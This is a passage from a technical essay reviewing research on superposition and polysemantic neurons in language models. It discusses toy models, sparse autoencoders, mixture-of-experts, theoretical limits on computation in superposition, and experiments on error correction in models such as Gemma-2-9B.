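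Rarity strengthens this effect. Suppose there are 1,000 such features instead of four. A neuron that fires for only one of them reduces the loss by about 0.008, because it rarely fires and so carries little information. A neuron that fires for 500 of them reduces it by 0.69, nearly 90 times as much. If training instead minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the number of features the neuron fired for would not affect the loss. The toy models of superposition use squared error, so they lack a pressure towards mixed neurons that is present in language models.

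We can distinguish merging from superposition by trying to separate the features that share a neuron. If the model has merged them, no decoder can recover them individually. In the 512-neuron layer, the dictionary separates Arabic from the other languages that activate the best-matching neuron, so merging isn't the whole explanation there. But Bricken and colleagues' result suggests that counting the inputs that excite a neuron can overstate how many features it stores, since some of those inputs may be indistinguishable to the rest of the model.

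### Rotated directions and features with several dimensions

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that feature directions need not line up with neurons, even in a layer with an activation function. In the earlier example of two rotated features, a ReLU destroys information only when both features are active. This seldom happens if the features are rare, so training puts little pressure on them to align with neurons. Sparsity therefore favours rotated codes as well as superposition.

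If rotation were the only cause of mixing, a dictionary with as many latents as neurons could describe the layer completely, and a larger one would add little. In Bricken and colleagues' model, whose MLP layer has 512 neurons, replacing the MLP activations with the output of a 4,096-latent SAE preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a 131,072-latent SAE preserved 94.5 per cent. This improvement far beyond 512 latents is evidence against a simple rotation. It isn't conclusive, because a large dictionary can also improve by splitting a few graded quantities into many narrow latents, or by adding latents for combinations such as "the" in mathematical text.

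Features that span several dimensions can also make a neuron seem to carry many features. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, a neuron in that plane could respond to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday without any superposition. Under this explanation, the inputs that activate a neuron should be related and next to each other in the arrangement. It works well for days, but badly for a neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean. It also doesn't exclude superposition, since several such planes can overlap.

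### Features that researchers describe wrongly

A neuron may seem to respond to unrelated things only because the researcher has the wrong list of features. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by computing

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

with one group of neurons for x + y and another for x − y. Someone who looked for neurons that respond to x or to y would find that all of them were mixed. With x + y and x − y as the features, all of them are clean.

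Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested one version of this mistake. A neuron that fires for both financial banks and river banks can look as if it combines two concepts when it may only be responding to the word "bank". They took 407 words with more than one meaning from a corpus in which people had labelled each word's sense. They then compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

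In all nine models, sentences that shared only a word produced more similar activations than sentences that shared only a meaning. For Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the extra similarity due to a shared word fell with depth, from 74 to 29 per cent of the range between unrelated and fully matched pairs, which suggests that later layers distinguish meanings better. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to these ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form.

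After correcting for word form, however, they reclassified only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 and 10.4 per cent on average across layers, leaving about nine in ten unexplained. They consider the reclassified share a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to each word.

Even the reclassified neurons may still respond to unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron "sense-blind" if it responds about equally to both meanings of a word, so a neuron that responded to both meanings of "bank" and also to HTTP requests would count as sense-blind. They apply the same test to SAE latents, and their main example is a latent that is sense-blind for 232 words and active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. But a latent that is active on nearly half of all inputs hardly identifies any word,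 so it looks more like one of the dense latents described earlier.

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a more general doubt in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts superposition as a fairly simple idea but questions the linear representation hypothesis, on which it depends. People often state that hypothesis too vaguely to tell which of its several versions they mean. Shi and colleagues report a similar distinction between the weak claim that models represent *some* concepts as directions and the strong claim that they represent *every* concept this way. Smith later commented that he should have been more confident and titled the post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

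If only the weak claim is true, we can still ask whether particular features, such as Arabic and Hebrew, share neurons, but there may be no complete list of features to compare with the number of neurons. This possibility is harder to test than the other explanations because a failure to find a complete dictionary could also be due to the method. The weak claim is enough for superposition if more than m of the features that are directions can be recovered.

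*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives some evidence that chance alone doesn't decide which features overlap. The researchers looked for pairs of SAE latents that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly. They report that such pairs recur across models with different architectures and training, and that they can use the interference to steer a model's behaviour. If random starting weights decided which features overlap, different models should have different pairs. Pairs should also differ between training runs of the simplest toy model of superposition, because its loss doesn't depend on which features share a dimension.

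Shared pairs therefore suggest that something in the data shapes the overlap. The features in a pair might tend to occur together in any large collection of text, or might be equally unlikely to occur together in all of them. Alternatively, Gong and colleagues may have misjudged some pairs as unrelated when the models had learned a real connection between them. The researchers find that models usually can't name a connection when asked, but a model may represent a connection that it can't describe.

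### Changing the network instead of the text

Weight decay changed how much features shared dimensions in toy networks trained on the same data, and a network's architecture can too. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested toy versions of mixture-of-experts models, an architecture that many current language models use. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each input.

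One experiment compared an ordinary network with three mixture-of-experts networks, which had 4, 10 and 20 experts. Each network had 20 hidden dimensions in total and was given 100 equally important features. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and the mixtures represented fewer as the number of experts rose. In a separate test with two or three features, the sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension disappeared once there were several experts.

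This is consistent with the toy account, because a router can send all the inputs with a certain feature to the same expert. The feature is then common among the inputs that this expert receives, even if it is rare overall, so the expert benefits less from making it share a dimension. The ordinary network's extra sharing was evidently useful, since its reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the mixtures, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

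The experiment changed more than the number of experts, though. As that number rose from 4 to 20, the width of each expert fell from five dimensions to one, and the number active at a time rose from one to five. Chaudhari and colleagues' measure of features per dimension also divides by the number of active experts. They define the routing weights in the formula as already rescaled, and if these weights add up to 1, the division automatically lowers the score of the larger mixtures. The experiment also used toy networks with known features, so it does not directly measure sharing in real mixture-of-experts language models.

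OpenAI researchers built language models with an architecture similar to GPT-2's, but forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections (*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*). They then removed everything that a model didn't need for a particular simple task. The remaining parts often included neurons that matched natural concepts, according to the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For a given model size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable.

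We would expect that trade-off if ordinary models benefit from sharing neurons. But having few connections limits every kind of mixing, including accidental overlap and rotated codes, so the result doesn't distinguish superposition from the other kinds. The researchers also looked at neurons that mattered for chosen tasks, which may be less mixed than the rest.

Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to be active at a time and did not get clean neurons, whereas limiting each neuron's connections apparently produced some. Ordinary text was sparse in both cases, so the sparsity of language can't by itself determine how mixed the neurons are.

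A more direct test would be to train identical models on text that is, for example, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent Arabic, and measure how many neurons in each model respond to both Arabic and other features. The toy account predicts less sharing as Arabic becomes more common. To distinguish superposition from the rival explanations, researchers would also have to check that features sharing a neuron can still be recovered separately, and repeat the training with layers of different widths.

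## Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only has to reproduce its input features, but a language model also has to derive new ones. To interpret the word "bank", an MLP layer might combine "this token is the word *bank*" with "this passage is about rivers" into a feature for river banks, which later layers would build on. Interference in the two original features can carry over into the new one, and errors can add up over dozens of layers.

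The argument from rarity is also weaker for computing with features than for storing them. Storing two independent features as opposites works well when they are rare, because it fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p² if each is active with probability p. But those are exactly the inputs on which their AND is true. When both features are 1, they cancel and leave the same activation as when both are 0, so no later layer can compute the AND from that activation.

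### The absolute-value circuit

Elhage and colleagues took a first step beyond storage by training a small network to compute absolute values. Each input xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between −1 and 1, and the correct output is |xᵢ|. The network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x),

y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

The toy model that computes absolute values has a ReLU on its hidden layer and separate weight matrices into and out of that layer, unlike the basic toy model. It needs the hidden ReLU because absolute value is not a linear function. One neuron can compute ReLU(xᵢ) and another ReLU(−xᵢ), and their sum is |xᵢ|. For example, if xᵢ is −0.4, the neurons give 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.4. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution, apart from differences in scale.

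The next experiment gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values without sharing neurons between features. Each feature was 20 per cent less important than the one before. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.3 or higher, every neuron served one feature. A few slightly mixed neurons appeared at p = 0.1, and at p = 0.03 a small number of highly mixed neurons handled features of low importance. At p = 0.001, where only about one input in 200 had more than one active feature, all the neurons were highly mixed.

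A hand-made example shows what rarity contributes. Four neurons, A to D, form six pairs. Assign one pair to each of six features, and let each neuron add up its three features before applying its ReLU. The output for the feature on A and B is

ReLU((A + B − C − D)/2).

If this feature is the only one active and has the value 0.6, A and B are both 0.6, and so is the output. If another feature is active instead, the subtraction cancels whatever reaches A or B, and the output is zero. Four more neurons can handle negative values in the same way. As long as only one feature is active at a time, these eight neurons compute six absolute values exactly, which would usually take twelve neurons. If the features on A–B and C–D are both 1, they cancel and both outputs are wrong.

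The trained circuit shows that each neuron can help compute several outputs when inputs are sparse. However, each output depends on a single input, so the circuit never combines features. Every input and output also has its own coordinate, so only the hidden layer has to represent more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues' broader hypothesis is that real networks noisily simulate much larger sparse ones. This would require layers that represent more features than they have neurons and can pass combinations of those features to each other.

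### Combining features in crowded layers

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of n on-off features. A single neuron can compute the AND of one pair as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with a million features, using one neuron per pair would take about 500 billion neurons.

In their construction, each neuron reads a random selection of the features and subtracts 1 from the total, so it fires when at least two of its features are active. To compute the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages all the neurons that read both. If both features are active, all these neurons fire. If only feature 1 of the two is active, a neuron in this group fires only if it also reads some other active feature, and averaging keeps these false signals small. This depends on sparsity, because the bound on the error in that case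 grows with the square of k, the number of active features.

If k has a fixed limit and each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed for all the pairs grows only as a power of log n. If the input features overlap too, the number grows no faster than about n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

These growth rates are a poor guide to networks of realistic size. When each input has its own coordinate, the proof uses a width of order log⁸n/ε², where ε is the permitted error. With a million features and an error of 0.5, that is about 5 billion neurons before constants. This is far fewer than 500 billion, but far more than any MLP layer has. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and cover only on-off features.

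In a deep network, later layers must also be able to use the features that earlier layers compute. If a layer merely separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, the gap between the two groups may be too small for any later MLP layer to use the feature in an AND. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within ε of the correct value on every permitted input, and they insert error-correction layers that round noisy values back towards 0 or 1. A network of width m could then simulate a circuit of width about m^1.5, using twice the circuit's depth, except on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

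The theorem also requires that only a few features be active at a time in each layer of the simulated circuit. Sparse features in the text don't ensure this. If 100 features are active, so are all 4,950 of their pairwise ANDs, and a feature that means "at least one of these features is active" is at least as common as the most common of them. Whether the derived features are sparse depends on what the model computes.

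Reading ANDs from a trained model would also not easily confirm such computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. Successfully probing for an AND therefore doesn't show that training produced it or that later layers use it.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive a lower limit on width by counting the tasks a network might have to perform. They assume that one architecture must be able to compute any list of c pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to tell the lists apart.

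A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying the AND of one pair takes 39 bits. A list of a million ANDs therefore takes 39 million bits, or 4.9 million weights of 8 bits each. A square matrix with that many weights has about 2,200 rows. The next table compares this number with the width that Vompa's formula gives for *storing* a million features, with two active at a time, a permitted error of 0.5 and a failure rate of at most 10 per cent.

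| Features stored, and ANDs computed | Width sufficient for storing | Minimum width for computing, with one square matrix of 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 270 | 2,200 |
| 100 million | 340 | 25,500 |

Increasing the number of features a hundredfold hardly changes the width needed to store them but multiplies the width needed for computing by almost twelve. In general, a width of order log c can be enough to store c features, whereas computing needs a width of at least order √(c log c) if each weight has a fixed number of bits. This means a layer of m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind, so its limit depends on how many weights it has.

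Making the features rarer does not remove this limit, since the limit holds even when at most two features are active at a time. Sparsity reduces interference, but the network still needs weights to specify which combinations it should compute.

This is consistent with the smaller widths that Hänni and colleagues obtain, because computing *all* pairs is a single task with a short description, and the counting argument gives no comparable limit for it. A model that uses only some of those pairs has to store the selection in later weights. A language model might also need less width than the table suggests if the features it computes followed a simple pattern.

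Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their limit. These use about √c · log c neurons and produce no errors that could accumulate across layers, but they assume that the number of active features stays below a fixed bound. Allowing k active features adds a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log n. For the 100 active features in our earlier example, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, so the guarantee is not useful for layers with as many active features as published SAEs suggest.

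With a separate readout neuron for every AND, the stored vector can be much narrower. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the width it needs if feature directions are random. For a million features with 100 active, their formulas give between 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, depending on the thresholds and how strictly errors are ruled out. That is roughly two to two and a half times the 11,400 dimensions we estimated for reading the features themselves, and at least five times the 4,096 available in the example. Computing the AND of every pair would also take 500 billion readout neurons, so the whole computation would still be very large even with a narrow vector.

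### The compressed-computation dispute

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide a trained example. Its network of 50 ReLU neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs, with a lower error than a network that computed the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50.

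Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network embedded its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them to the output. This left a little of each input in the outputs for the others. Algebraically, the neurons were learning

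y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes the inputs, instead of ReLU(x) alone.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing. Random mixing matrices worked too, and the error fell as they made the mixing stronger, up to a point. A hand-built network derived from M reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage, so the mechanism remains partly unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

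Linear algebra explains why the network without mixing gained nothing when inputs were very sparse. Suppose one input is 1 and the rest are 0. The network's responses to the 100 possible inputs form a 100 × 100 table, which should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the output is a linear function of 50 neurons, the table has rank at most 50, and its total squared error is at least 50. Computing half the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest reaches that minimum, so sharing neurons among more functions can match this error but not beat it, as in the linear toy network. The absolute-value circuit can escape this limit because it applies another ReLU to its output.

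The comparison changes if the loss is the sum of the fourth powers of the errors. The simple solution makes 50 errors of size 1, so its loss is also 50. If the network instead produces half the correct value for every active output and spreads the remaining error evenly over the other outputs, the loss falls to about 6.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested such a loss on a version without mixing. Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02. A network trained on the squared error again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. A network trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. The results were similar to those for the fourth power at every exponent they tried above 2, starting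 at 2.5.

In the fourth-power network, each feature activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. Networks built from the same sets with only three adjustable numbers had a loss just 13 per cent higher. The computation is approximate. Shi and colleagues report that the average output has only about 0.81 of the correct slope, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't fully explain the individual weights.

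The later papers are compatible with each other, and Heimersheim is an author of all three. The 2025 network probably did not compute in superposition, while the one trained on fourth powers probably did. The comparison between the two losses is the most informative for the argument about language, because the inputs were equally sparse in both cases but the network shared neurons across all the functions in only one. Language models train on the error of their next-token predictions, which is neither of these losses, so we can't tell from these experiments which case they resemble.

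### Looking for error correction in language models

If language models compute with overlapping features over many layers, the theory suggests they should correct errors along the way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this. Interference adds small amounts along many feature directions, whereas a newly active feature adds a large amount along one, so error correction should suppress the small amounts and let the large one through.

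This can be tested with a push split evenly between two perpendicular feature directions. Such a push moves the activation only 71 per cent as far along each direction as a push of the same size along one direction. If each feature has its own threshold, the split push would therefore have to be 41 per cent larger to cross one. If the model responded only to overall size, the split push would not have to be larger.

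The researchers changed the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 short web texts. They rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones eventually broke through this plateau. For two directions, let a and b be the components of the push along each at the point of breakthrough, and let a₀ and b₀ be the values required when pushing along one direction alone. They fitted the curve

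(a/a₀)ʳ + (b/b₀)ʳ = 1.

An exponent of r = 2 means that mixtures cross the threshold as easily as single directions. If the directions had fully separate thresholds, r would be infinite. Dividing by a₀ and b₀ ensures that a large r doesn't merely reflect the model's high sensitivity to one direction.

They tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. MELBO directions come from a search for pushes with the largest downstream effect. The third kind came from the most active latents of an SAE. The controls were principal components, random directions, and average differences between unrelated texts. The last column of the table gives the extra size that an even mixture needs, calculated from the median exponent.

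| Directions | Mean r (95% interval) | Median r | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

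The effect is small but consistent. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, texts, thresholds and measures of response. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

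They argue that imperfect estimates of the features make the measured exponent too low. In a toy denoising network with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. But this network has random connections instead of trained ones, and its activation function, tanh³, strongly suppresses small inputs by design. The result confirms that the method can detect error correction, but we can't use it to convert a language model's exponent into an amount of correction.

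The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Differences between unrelated texts share the general shape of the activations, so this shape alone doesn't produce the higher exponents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave other explanations open. The plateaus could come from a general robustness that models learn for other reasons, or a model might push unusual activations back towards a curved surface where normal ones lie, without correcting fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximise the exponent did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

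I think another gap matters more for superposition. The researchers treat r > 2 as a prediction of superposition because, if r = 2, the response depends on at most m independent sensitivities, which cannot single out more than m feature directions. But a model with fewer features than dimensions could also produce an exponent above 2 by filtering noise from each feature separately. The contrastive test used 33 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Showing that the model protects more features than it has dimensions would require finding the effect for more than m separate features in the same layer.

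### From sparse text to shared computation

If the features of text are sparse enough inside a layer, we have reason to expect that the layer *can* store more of them than it has dimensions. For the model to compute with that many features, the features that each layer derives must also be sparse, the weights must have room to specify them, and errors must stay small enough for the next layer to use the results. Counting how often people, places and topics occur in text is not direct evidence for any of these conditions.

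The useful combinations also tend to involve features that occur together. A model benefits from a feature for river banks because "bank" and rivers appear in the same passages, so it can't rely on the two rarely being active together. Sparsity can still help by limiting how many other features interfere at the same time, as it does in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Measuring how many features are active when an MLP layer combines two of them would therefore be more informative than measuring how rare either one is in the corpus.
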